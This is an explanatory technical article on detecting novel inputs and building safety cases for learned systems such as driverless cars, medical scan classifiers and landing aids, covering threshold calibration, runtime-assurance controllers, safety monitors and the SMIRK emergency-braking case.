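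Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with high scores for familiar inputs, and the detector accepts anything above $\lambda_t$. After each novel input whose label arrives, the system sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(m_t - \alpha),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the detector missed the input and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a step size. With a target of 5%, a miss raises the threshold by 0.95γ and a catch lowers it by 0.05γ.

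The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After *T* labelled novelties, the average miss rate differs from α by exactly

$$\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

The threshold stays bounded. Once it reaches 1, the detector accepts nothing and so misses nothing, which makes the threshold fall, and below 0 the detector accepts everything and misses every novelty, which makes it rise. The numerator therefore never exceeds 1 + γ in size. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 labelled novelties, the average miss rate is within about 1 percentage point of the target, however the inputs changed and even if an attacker chose every one.

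But a detector can meet its average error rate and still make many errors in a short time. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.9 and a hospital sees only novelties that score around 0.1. After 1,600 catches, the threshold has drifted down to 0.1. Then a new disease arrives whose scans score 0.9, and the detector misses about 84 of them in a row before the threshold rises enough to catch one. Over the whole period, it missed 84 novelties out of 1,684, which is the promised 5.0%, but all 84 patients had the same disease and may have come in the same week. If cars met a new kind of object in the same storm, the 84 misses could fall within one hour.

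A larger step shortens the run of misses, but it makes the threshold change sharply after every label. The operator can also set a minimum threshold. A minimum of 0.7 shortens the run in the example from 84 misses to about 21, and the upper limit on the average still holds, but there are more false alarms in quiet periods.

The rule also needs labels for the novelties that the detector accepted. If only a random 1% of inputs are labeled, the 84 misses that move the threshold correspond to about 8,400 misses in all. The labels may come late, too. Leong, who mentions adaptive conformal inference as future work for language model safety filters, notes that labels for such filters typically don't arrive in real time, so a loss of accuracy may go unnoticed for days or weeks.

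### How many labels it takes

Even to show with 95% confidence that the missed-novelty rate is below 5%, an operator needs the experts to label 59 novelties with no misses among them. As with the rule of three, this is because a system that missed 5% of novelties would have just under a 5% chance (0.95<sup>59</sup>) of catching all 59. If there is one miss, the operator needs 93 labelled novelties.

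Fifty-nine is a small number, but finding 59 novelties can take a great deal of work. If one input in 1,000 is novel and experts audit a random 1% of inputs, one input in 100,000 is both novel and audited. The operator needs

$$\frac{59}{0.001 \times 0.01} = 5.9 \text{ million}$$

inputs, of which the experts label 59,000. At one minute per label, that is about six months of full-time work for one person.

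A hospital that takes 1,000 scans a day would need 16 years to collect the inputs, while a chatbot with 10 million prompts a day would need about 14 hours. Using labels to control the error rate is therefore much more practical for a popular online service than for a hospital, although people who attack a chatbot may change their wording within days.

Labelling every flagged input as well, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do, hardly shortens the wait, because the scarce evidence is about accepted inputs. If a 1% audit of those finds no novelties, there could still be almost 300 among them, since the chance of overlooking all of them is about 5%. To show that 300 misses would be less than 5% of the total, the experts would have to find about 5,700 novelties among the flagged inputs, which takes 5.7 million inputs. The extra labels do improve the threshold, but if the detector flags 5% of known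 inputs, the experts would have to label another 285,000.

The benefit of auditing is proportional to the number of audits. For the margin ψ, if 5% of novelties are getting through, cutting the audit rate from 20% to 1% means the system needs roughly five times as many novelties to reach the same precision. These figures are all for a target of 5%. The 0.1% limit in the earlier road-vehicle example requires about 3,000 novelties without a miss, and finding that many by audit would take 300 million inputs and 3 million labels.

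### Recalibrating without labels

Because labels are expensive, many researchers have tried to adjust a detector using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. It is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher whose code was not yet public, so the measurements deserve some caution, but readers can check the main proof by hand.

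Balachandran tested detectors in 96 settings, each combining a network, a set of known data and a set of novel data, across photographs, text and scanned documents. Thresholds set once on the training data and never updated produced a false-alarm rate of 19.4%, against a target of 10%. The known test inputs were more spread out in the network's internal representation than the training data. Shifting the calibration data to the new average did not help. Correcting both the average and the spread removed about 75% of the excess false alarms when the correction used the true values, but only about 38% when the system had to estimate those values from the stream.

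Part of this excess was probably avoidable. A threshold set on held-out known inputs from the test data gave an error rate of 10.0%, so a developer who keeps a calibration batch out of training may start much closer to the target. That batch also goes out of date once the known inputs change.

Another remedy is to reuse old labelled examples, giving more weight to those that resemble current inputs. Leong tried this on four safety filters after a shift, and it failed for three of them without any sign of an error. The method estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, but old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart in the filters' internal representations that every old example got the minimum weight. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions beforehand improved results for one type of shift.

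### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors keep a memory of examples and add to it as they run. One design stores the inputs that look most novel and flags later inputs that resemble them. Nobody checks whether the stored inputs are novel, so the detector learns from its own predictions.

Balachandran found that updating the detector this way works badly when novelties are rare and arrive in bursts, as one would expect of a new disease or a new attack. More than 90% of the examples in the "novel" memory were known inputs. Updating lowered the AUC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the whole experiment with new random streams. When 1% of inputs were novel and came in bursts, updating made the detector worse in all 96 settings.

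The detector adds a fixed share of each batch to its memory, even if the batch contains nothing novel. If it must store a tenth of all inputs and only 1% are novel, at least nine in ten stored examples will be known inputs. These mistakes then make similar known inputs look novel, so the detector stores those too.

Balachandran describes both effects with a straight line. If a share ρ of the memory is already wrong, then on average a share *a* + *b*ρ of the next additions will be wrong. The memory settles where the two shares are equal, at

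$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b},$$

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. The measured values of *a* and *b* lead to these results:

| Share of inputs that are novel | *a* | *b* | Share of the memory that ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Balachandran presents the problem mainly as a feedback loop, in which *b* plays the same role as the reproduction number in an epidemic. But the table suggests that the loop matters little in the most realistic case, when novelties are rarest. In that case *b* is close to zero, and nearly all the damage comes from the fixed quota. The loop matters more when novelties are common, but then the memory ends up mostly correct.

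The preprint's remedy is a gate on what enters the memory. The gate compares each input with a fixed set of known examples collected before deployment, never with the memory, and admits the input only if it looks more unusual than about 99.4% of those examples. The gate has no quota to fill, so a batch without novelties adds almost nothing. In 4,800 simulated streams, wrong examples never made up more than 11.1% of the memory, and the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% against a target of 10%.

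The gate prevented the collapse, but it did not make updating worthwhile. The gated detector caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer novelties than a detector that had no memory and used the full 10% allowance for false alarms. Balachandran acknowledges this and claims only that the gate is safe. That safety is limited because the gate controls false alarms and the contents of the memory, but not missed novelties. When a simulated attacker altered novel inputs to resemble known ones, false alarms stayed low and the memory stayed clean, but the share of novelties caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

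The guarantee also requires the frozen examples to have the same distribution as the known inputs the system receives. The distributions matched in the experiments because Balachandran drew the frozen examples from the test data. After a background shift, the distributions would differ and the gate would admit more wrong examples.

### Harmless drift or real novelty?

Balachandran's separate method for that situation sets the threshold from the unlabelled stream itself. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel. If the detector flags a share α(1 − π) of the stream, the false-alarm rate is at most α(1 − π)/(1 − π) = α, which it reaches only if every flagged input is known. With α = 10% and π = 5%, the detector flags the most unusual 9.5% of inputs. In the worst case, all of them are among the 95% that are known, and the false-alarm rate is 9.5/95 = 10%.

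The operator needs only an upper limit on the share of inputs that are novel, and doesn't need to know which inputs those are or what they look like. The operator can set this limit by policy, such as "we design for at most 5%". The method can also estimate it from the stream, but that estimate is reliable only under a condition that nobody can check without labels.

Balachandran tested the version with the estimate in 1,695 cases where at most 10% of inputs were novel and drift had pushed the false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold to at least 12%. The new threshold kept the rate below 10% in every case, with an average of 4.2%. It typically caught only about two thirds of the novelties that a threshold set with labelled data would have caught.

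Balachandran compares two possible worlds to prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the proof, the tail is the most unusual-looking 10% of the known training inputs.

- In the drift world there are no novel inputs. The known inputs have changed so that tail-like ones are more common.
- In the novelty world the known inputs are just as they were in training, but 5% of the stream is novel and looks exactly like the tail.

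In the novelty world, the tail-like inputs are the novel 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, or 14.5% of the stream in total. If the drift world has the same 14.5%, with the same mix of scores, the two unlabelled streams are identical, so any method without labels must treat them the same way.

In the drift world every alarm is false, so a method that keeps false alarms to 10% may flag at most 10% of the stream. Even if it spends all of this on the tail, it flags at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the tail-like inputs. In the novelty world the novel inputs are spread through the tail just like the rest of it, so the same method catches at most 69% of them. In general, the share caught can't exceed

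$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

The cap tightens quickly as the operator asks for fewer false alarms:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | 1% of inputs novel | 5% novel | 10% novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

The argument has the same form as the four-pattern proof by Chaudhari and colleagues, in which two explanations also predicted the same data, but it quantifies the loss. That figure is for an unfavourable case. The cap doesn't apply to novelties that look stranger than any known input, and a method without labels might catch all of them. The two thirds measured in the experiments is close to 69%, but Balachandran points out that this doesn't show the method is nearly as good as possible, because the novelties in the tests were not the worst kind.

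A few labels would resolve the ambiguity, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. In the novelty world, 34% of tail-like inputs (5 of every 14.5) are novel, and in the drift world none are. An expert, who would be looking at flagged inputs anyway, could label eight tail-like inputs chosen at random. In the novelty world, the chance that none of the eight is novel is only 3.4%.

This takes so little effort only because the novel inputs in the example all look unusual. If one input in 1,000 is novel and the detector misses 5% of the novel inputs, an expert looking for the missed ones has to search the accepted inputs, where about one in 19,000 is novel.

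## Can the system stay safe when its detector fails?

An engineer who can't bound the missed-novelty rate can assume that the detector misses every novel input and look for other ways to limit the harm. Under that assumption, the rest of the system in the vehicle with the risk budget had to reduce the hazard rate a thousandfold.

The simplest measures are a narrow operational design domain and a lower speed. Lower speed helps partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's test vehicle, needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 9 metres from 25 mph. Engineers can also limit what the system may do without a person's approval. Software that only moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue can do less damage than software that sends patients home.

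A speed limit is easy to enforce, because the car can measure its own speed whatever is on the road. A rule such as "no fog" is harder to enforce, because the system has to recognise fog. Such limits also make the system less useful, and a car that never exceeds 10 mph may not be worth building.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can regain some of that usefulness by letting the learned system act freely as long as a simpler controller could still take over safely. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

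In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain the switching rule with a car driving towards a wall. It isn't enough to check that the car hasn't hit the wall yet, because a car two feet away at 100 mph passes that check and will certainly crash. The monitor has to check whether the car can still stop. If the car is at distance *d* and speed *v*, and can brake at a rate *a*, it can stop as long as

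$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

The states that meet this condition form the safe set. The monitor lets the learned controller drive while the car is well inside the safe set. When the car gets close to the edge, the monitor switches to the safe controller, which brakes. For a car 50 metres from the wall that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the edge is at about 59 mph.

For this to guarantee safety, engineers have to prove three things:

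- From any state in the safe set, the safe controller can keep the system in that set indefinitely, with the brakes and steering it actually has.
- The monitor never allows an action that would take the system out of the set before the safe controller can act.
- The system starts in the safe set, and the real vehicle behaves like the one in the proof, including its delays and its grip on the road.

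The system then starts safe, and every action either keeps it safe or is replaced by one that does. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller can fail on every novel input without making the system unsafe, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

The US Air Force has used the same idea with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and starts that manoeuvre when the path, plus a safety margin, would meet the terrain. The system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground without needing to detect that the pilot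 was unconscious.

False alarms were still a serious concern. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and made the system wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This delay was possible because the manoeuvre was simple and its result predictable. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when equipment it relies on has failed, so it offers no protection at those times.

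The guarantee reduces performance when engineers can prove less than the backup controller can do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out that the learned controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the backup controller's safe region. If they can prove only 5 metres per second squared of braking for the car above, the speed limit at 50 metres falls from 59 to 50 mph. Jäger and colleagues recover some of this freedom for mobile robots by computing the safe region for current conditions during operation and by choosing between several backup controllers.

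### Detecting obstacles without recognising them

The wall example assumes the monitor has the correct distance. Auto GCAS gets its distances from a stored terrain map, but a driverless car has to sense what is in front of it. If the monitor relies on the same network as the learned controller, an obstacle the network misses will also be missing from the monitor's calculation.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore give the safety layer its own obstacle detector. It uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric algorithm that groups nearby points into objects. An earlier analysis showed that the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

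$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose that *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The algorithm then detects anything 1 metre tall within 40 metres, and anything 60 centimetres tall within 20 metres. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in time for the taller obstacle from about 46 mph and for the shorter one from about 30 mph. Objects under 20 centimetres tall get no guarantee at any speed.

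This guarantee covers novel inputs because the algorithm treats a sofa and a horse alike if they are equally tall. The guarantee assumes that the LiDAR and brakes work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. It doesn't cover someone crossing the road, as the woman in Tempe was.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned system ignore an obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none of the runs with it. Each run with the safety layer ended once the car had stopped, so the car never completed the route. In a separate test with a planner that could use the safety layer's warnings to change its route, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

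Unnecessary stops were a larger problem. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the learned system alone completed all ten runs safely, but an earlier version of the safety layer stopped the car in nine of them. The new version uses the learned system's lane detection to tell which lane an obstacle is in. If the obstacle is in the next lane, it normally eases off the throttle instead of braking. This version completed seven runs.

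Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified outputs like these. Bansal and colleagues prove that using such an output doesn't weaken the guarantee against a faulty obstacle detector, provided that lane detection works and neither function depends on the other. But in their experiment, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, so an unfamiliar scene might well disrupt both at once. If the network then placed a missed obstacle in the wrong lane, the safety layer might ease off the throttle when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no guarantee when both functions fail, and that the risk is then higher than in the earlier version.

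### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Some tasks have no simple method that could replace the learned one. Dario and colleagues studied one such task, finding the runway in images taken during landing, and surrounded the network with three monitors:

- **Operating conditions:** this monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach path, using separate sensors.
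- **Novel inputs:** this monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and amount of edges. It rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training.
- **Model behaviour:** this monitor compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections in training, and rejects results outside that range.

By this classification, most of the detectors in earlier sections are model-behaviour monitors, because they use the network's outputs or internal values.

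Dario and colleagues first discarded about a third of the original training images, which fell outside the stated operating conditions. The network learned from the remaining 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A result counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

The three measures come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

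| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Novel inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the network's errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three accepted, compared with 20.2% of images without monitors. The model-behaviour monitor caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected, while the other two were only slightly better than random rejection on this test.

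The comparison slightly understates how well the operating-conditions monitor works, because that monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approach path even when the network handles them correctly. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The study also shows that a narrow operating domain can be hard to enforce. The stated conditions included clear daylight and no fog, but the images had no weather data, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles. It would have accepted a foggy image if the position and angles were within the limits.

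### When model and monitor fail together

A monitor's value depends on how often it misses the errors that the model actually makes:

$$P(\text{error gets through}) = P(\text{model errs}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it, given that the model errs}).$$

Suppose the model errs on 1% of inputs and the monitor misses 5% of those errors. Then 0.05% of inputs lead to an undetected error. But the 5% may come from a test on different errors. If the monitor misses 60% of this model's errors, 0.6% of inputs lead to an undetected error, which is 12 times as many. A distribution shift can also raise both rates at once. If the model errs on 10% of inputs and the monitor misses 60% of those errors, the figure is 6% of inputs, or 120 times the original.

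In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with blur, fog, extra brightness or random noise, each at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The model-behaviour monitor caught the error on 4.7% of all images and missed it on 76.9%, so it missed 94% of the errors, up from 80% on undamaged images.

This monitor also rejected 46% of the images that the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. The network was therefore more likely to be wrong on an image that passed the monitor than on one picked at random. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network's internal workings, so whatever disturbs the network disturbs them too. Another, simpler reason may be that the monitor examines the internal values behind each runway the network reports, so if noise makes the network report no runway,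 the monitor may have nothing to examine.

The novel-input monitor, which doesn't use the network, rejected every image with the strongest noise. But it failed on medium-strength frosted-glass blur, where it caught 16% of the network's errors and rejected 22% of its correct results. Making the monitor independent of the network prevents one cause of shared failure, but both can still fail on the same image.

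Adding a different sensor helps more if the same conditions don't degrade both. Fog, for example, can affect a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. Developers can estimate how often two sensors fail together in conditions they have tested, but they can't measure this for kinds of input the system hasn't encountered.

### Novelty and danger are different things

A novel input is dangerous only if it leads the system to do something harmful. A car can safely pass an unfamiliar sculpture on the pavement, but the same sculpture may be deadly in the car's lane. A detector that scores only how strange an object looks gives the sculpture the same score in both places. The car can also crash into a familiar object, such as an ordinary van that brakes suddenly.

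In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, then measured how closely the resulting motion resembled the training data. In many settings, the motion was very unlike the training data but the pole stayed up, so a novelty detector would have raised many alarms while the system was working. On average, the network performed well when the mass changed, but it did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths.

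A better novelty detector wouldn't solve this problem. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on simulated agents with faults such as corrupted observations or faulty controls. At a threshold that caught 95% of the abnormal steps, the best detector still flagged 12.8% of normal steps. Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show which faults were dangerous.

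Lin and colleagues predict danger directly. Their monitor uses a vehicle's last five positions to predict the next five, then calculates a safety margin,

$$\rho = (\text{smallest predicted distance to any obstacle}) - (\text{minimum permitted distance}).$$

A negative ρ means the vehicle is about to get too close to something. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ falls below an allowance *C*. It sets *C* from its recent errors using adaptive conformal inference, the method from the previous section that controls only a long-run average. Here, the method doesn't need an expert to label anything, because five steps later the vehicle's own records show how close it came to an obstacle, and the monitor can then calculate its error and update *C*.

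Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small-scale race car used 21 LiDAR beams to drive through a square of corridors, and the researchers removed some beams or added noise. In the other, they trained a race car with one other car on the track and tested it with up to five. The table gives results for the most severe version of each change. "Caught" is the share of real violations that the monitor predicted, and "correct" is the share of its alarms that were real.

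| Change | Prediction alone | With the allowance *C* | With *C* and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LiDAR beams missing | 48% caught, 100% correct | 56% caught, 92% correct | 94% caught, 76% correct |
| Noisy LiDAR | 79% caught, 97% correct | 96% caught, 61% correct | 98% caught, 79% correct |
| Up to five other cars | 82% caught, 71% correct | 97% caught, 54% correct | 98% caught, 59% correct |

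With retraining, the alarms came almost as early as they could, on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead out of a possible five. (A violation meant coming within 0.3 metres of a wall or 5.4 metres of another car, so many were probably not crashes.)

These results are impressive for such large changes, but the last column describes the monitor after Lin and colleagues had retrained its predictor on situations where its errors had been large, separately for different changes. The middle column is a better guide to how the monitor performs when it first encounters a change. In that column, with five beams missing, the monitor failed to predict 44% of the violations.

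The formal guarantee is also weak over short periods. With Lin and colleagues' settings, if the monitor raises no alarm for *T* steps, the vehicle's average probability of being safe over that time is at least

$$0.9 - \frac{21}{T}.$$

For 200 steps, the guaranteed probability is 79.5%. The true probability may be much higher, but a safety engineer would want a far stronger guarantee.

More seriously for an open-world system, the monitor needs error-free positions for the vehicle and every obstacle. If the car's perception misses an unfamiliar object, the monitor will predict a clear road. Lin and colleagues deliberately assume error-free positions so that they can study predicting danger separately from detecting objects. A real car would need to combine their monitor with something like the independent LiDAR detector, and the combined system would also have that detector's limits.

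A monitor that predicts danger still makes better use of alarms than one that detects novelty. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and should ideally intervene only when an error is hazardous. A monitor can be that selective only if it accounts for what the vehicle is about to do.

### Is there a safe state?

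Everything so far assumes that the safe controller has a safe state to move the system into. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of states that a vehicle can maintain. Ground vehicles and helicopters can stop in a safe place, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. These states remain safe for very different lengths of time.

A parked car is the easiest case. It can stay where it is for as long as necessary, so a false alarm only causes a delay.

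A car stopped in a traffic lane is less safe. It can't drive into anything, but another vehicle can drive into it, and the proof about its brakes doesn't cover that. Its safety also depends on how many other cars stop at the same time. In the San Francisco blackout, stationary robotaxis added to the congestion. A stronger design would have the safe controller pull over to the roadside, but steering, changing lanes and finding a gap would require much of the perception that engineers left out to keep the controller simple.

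An aircraft that can't find the runway can abandon the landing, climb and try again. This is safe while fuel lasts, and it works well if the attempts are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft has fuel for three attempts and abandons each with 41% probability, the rate at which the three monitors together rejected undamaged images. If the attempts are independent, all three fail about 7% of the time. In the heaviest simulated fog, the novel-input monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71% of them. At that rate, all three attempts would fail 85% of the time. Even this calculation is optimistic, because the same fog would probably still be there on the second and third attempts. The aircraft would need another airport within range, or a pilot or instrument that could land it without the network.

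For a patient awaiting treatment, there may be no safe state. If a detector flags a scan and the system gives no answer, the illness continues. With sepsis, each hour of delay raises the risk of death, so a system that waits whenever it is uncertain can cause deaths even if it never makes a wrong diagnosis. The usual fallback is review by a doctor, which works well only if one is free in time.

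## How can a safety case be argued for an open-world system?

Speed limits, backup controllers and monitors each reduce risk under particular conditions. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues that such measures together make a system acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a top claim, splits it into smaller claims, and supports each of the smallest with evidence, such as a proof or a test report.

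For the brain-scan software, the top claim might be that one hospital can safely use it to sort scans. Smaller claims might be that the classifier is accurate on known diseases, that the detector sends unfamiliar scans to a radiologist, and that a radiologist reads those scans within a day. The argument also relies on unproven assumptions, such as that the hospital will keep its current scanner.

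Uber published a framework for its own safety case in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash, and safety engineers discussed it on a mailing list. *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (Morgan, 2019) quotes M. A. Jackson, who argued that designers must state their assumptions about the environment and assess the risk that each may fail. Jackson's example was Apollo 11. Its designers had no control over the space between the Earth and the Moon, but they could rely on their assumptions about it because they understood it better than anyone understands a city street.

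A good case also records objections, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, "Nobody has tested the detector on stroke scans" is an objection to the claim about unfamiliar scans. The developer can answer it with a test or narrow the claim to exclude strokes. If neither is possible, the objection stays in the document as a doubt, and someone with the authority to accept it must decide whether to do so. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether the developer looked for problems.

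### A complete case for an emergency brake

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains a full safety case for the learned part of an emergency-braking system called SMIRK. The system runs only in a driving simulator, and the researchers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. Even so, their industrial partners were so reluctant to appear liable in any way that the team removed most details of which company did what.

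SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads by braking for pedestrians. It decides in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the system examines the latest camera image.
2. A YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If the network reports one, a novelty detector examines that part of the image. The detector is an autoencoder, which flags the picture as novel if its rebuilt copy differs too much from the original.
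4. A few fixed rules catch absurdities, such as a pedestrian who flies.
5. If the combined result is confident enough, the car brakes at full power.

An alarm from this novelty detector *prevents* braking and leaves the driver in charge. Borg and colleagues chose this response after a hazard analysis. They judged that a driver could still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but could do nothing about an unnecessary emergency stop, which might also kill someone.

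The top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. That domain covers only clear days with the sun overhead, single-lane rural roads, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. Within it, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues divide this into two requirements, recognising pedestrians and rejecting inputs that don't resemble the training data.

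They then set numerical limits, and engineers who had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 simulated images. The images showed three people and two geometric shapes that the developers had not used.

| Requirement | Network alone | With the novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
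| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least 10 images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

The network alone produced too many false detections. The novelty detector rejected every geometric shape and brought the rate well below the limit, so the case depends on it. (Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the network had outlined badly. Braking for them would have been correct.)

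Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement, but the last row of the table is doubtful. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but they use a limit of 3% in their results section. The system with its detector meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The detector also made the system miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. Their breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that the detector caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of them were images of a male construction worker. The three people in the training images wore casual or business clothes. The detector seems to have worked as designed by flagging someone who looked unfamiliar, but he was a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues discuss the system's weakness with distant children and partly hidden people, but not this result.

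These rejections matter more because once the detector flags an object, SMIRK treats it as novel for the rest of the encounter, so a clear image a moment later can't trigger the brakes.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrians started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 further scenarios, and it passed again when the testers randomly varied the numbers in all 38 scenarios by up to 10%.

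### The step that fails

The safety case depends on SMIRK continuing to meet its requirements in operation. To support this, Borg and colleagues claim that the design sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs and responds to them acceptably. Their evidence for both claims is the safety mechanism built around the novelty detector.

This step fails if the error rate has no bound. In the tests, the detector rejected spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids. (The developers had used a fifth shape, the cylinder, in training and tuning.) The argument needs it to reject inputs unlike the training data in general, which would require a limit on the missed-novelty rate. Even for geometric shapes, 26 successful runs only support an upper limit of about 11%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, and they support no limit for a deer, a scarecrow or a life-size photograph of a person on the side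 of a van.

In the simulator, this gap does little damage. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears there unless somebody has written it into a script, so SMIRK operates in a closed world. On a real road, the argument could fail in several ways:

- The network mistakes a new kind of object for a pedestrian, the detector accepts it, and the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop.
- Background shift, such as a new style of coat or low winter sun, makes the detector flag real pedestrians, and the car doesn't brake for them. If the detector flagged 40% of them, the network's own accuracy would be no help to those people.
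- The network overlooks a pedestrian in fog. The novelty detector never examines the image, because it runs only after the network has reported someone.

An early version of the detector examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. It couldn't reject the shapes, because they changed too little of the image, so the team restricted it to the area around the supposed pedestrian. The detector was also unreliable at close range, and the final version ignores anything less than 10 metres away.

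Relying on the driver to respond to an alarm is acceptable only if the driver is watching the road, and the operator in Tempe wasn't. A driverless car would need a different fallback.

### Rebuilding the argument on stated assumptions

A developer who can't limit the detector's errors needs a case that doesn't depend on such a limit. The top claim then becomes conditional: the system is acceptably safe while certain assumptions hold, and it stops operating soon after one of them fails. Each assumption needs a monitor that checks it and a response for when it fails. For a version of SMIRK on real roads, part of the case might look like this:

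| Assumption | Monitor | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is daylight and dry | Light and rain sensors | Switch SMIRK off and tell the driver |
| The car is on an approved rural road at up to 70 km/h | Satellite position and speedometer | Switch SMIRK off and tell the driver |
| The driver is ready to brake | Camera that follows the driver's eyes | Sound a warning, then slow the car |
| The detector rejects at most 5% of real pedestrians | People label a random sample of the objects the radar found | Suspend SMIRK in every car |

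The first three monitors do not need to recognise anything novel, so engineers can test them by conventional means. Like any audit, the last one needs labels and will react slowly.

The speed of the response determines how much risk a failed assumption adds. If an assumption fails *f* times per hour of operation, the system continues for an average of *t* hours afterwards, and the hazard rate during that time is *h*, then

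$$\text{added hazard rate} = f \times t \times h.$$

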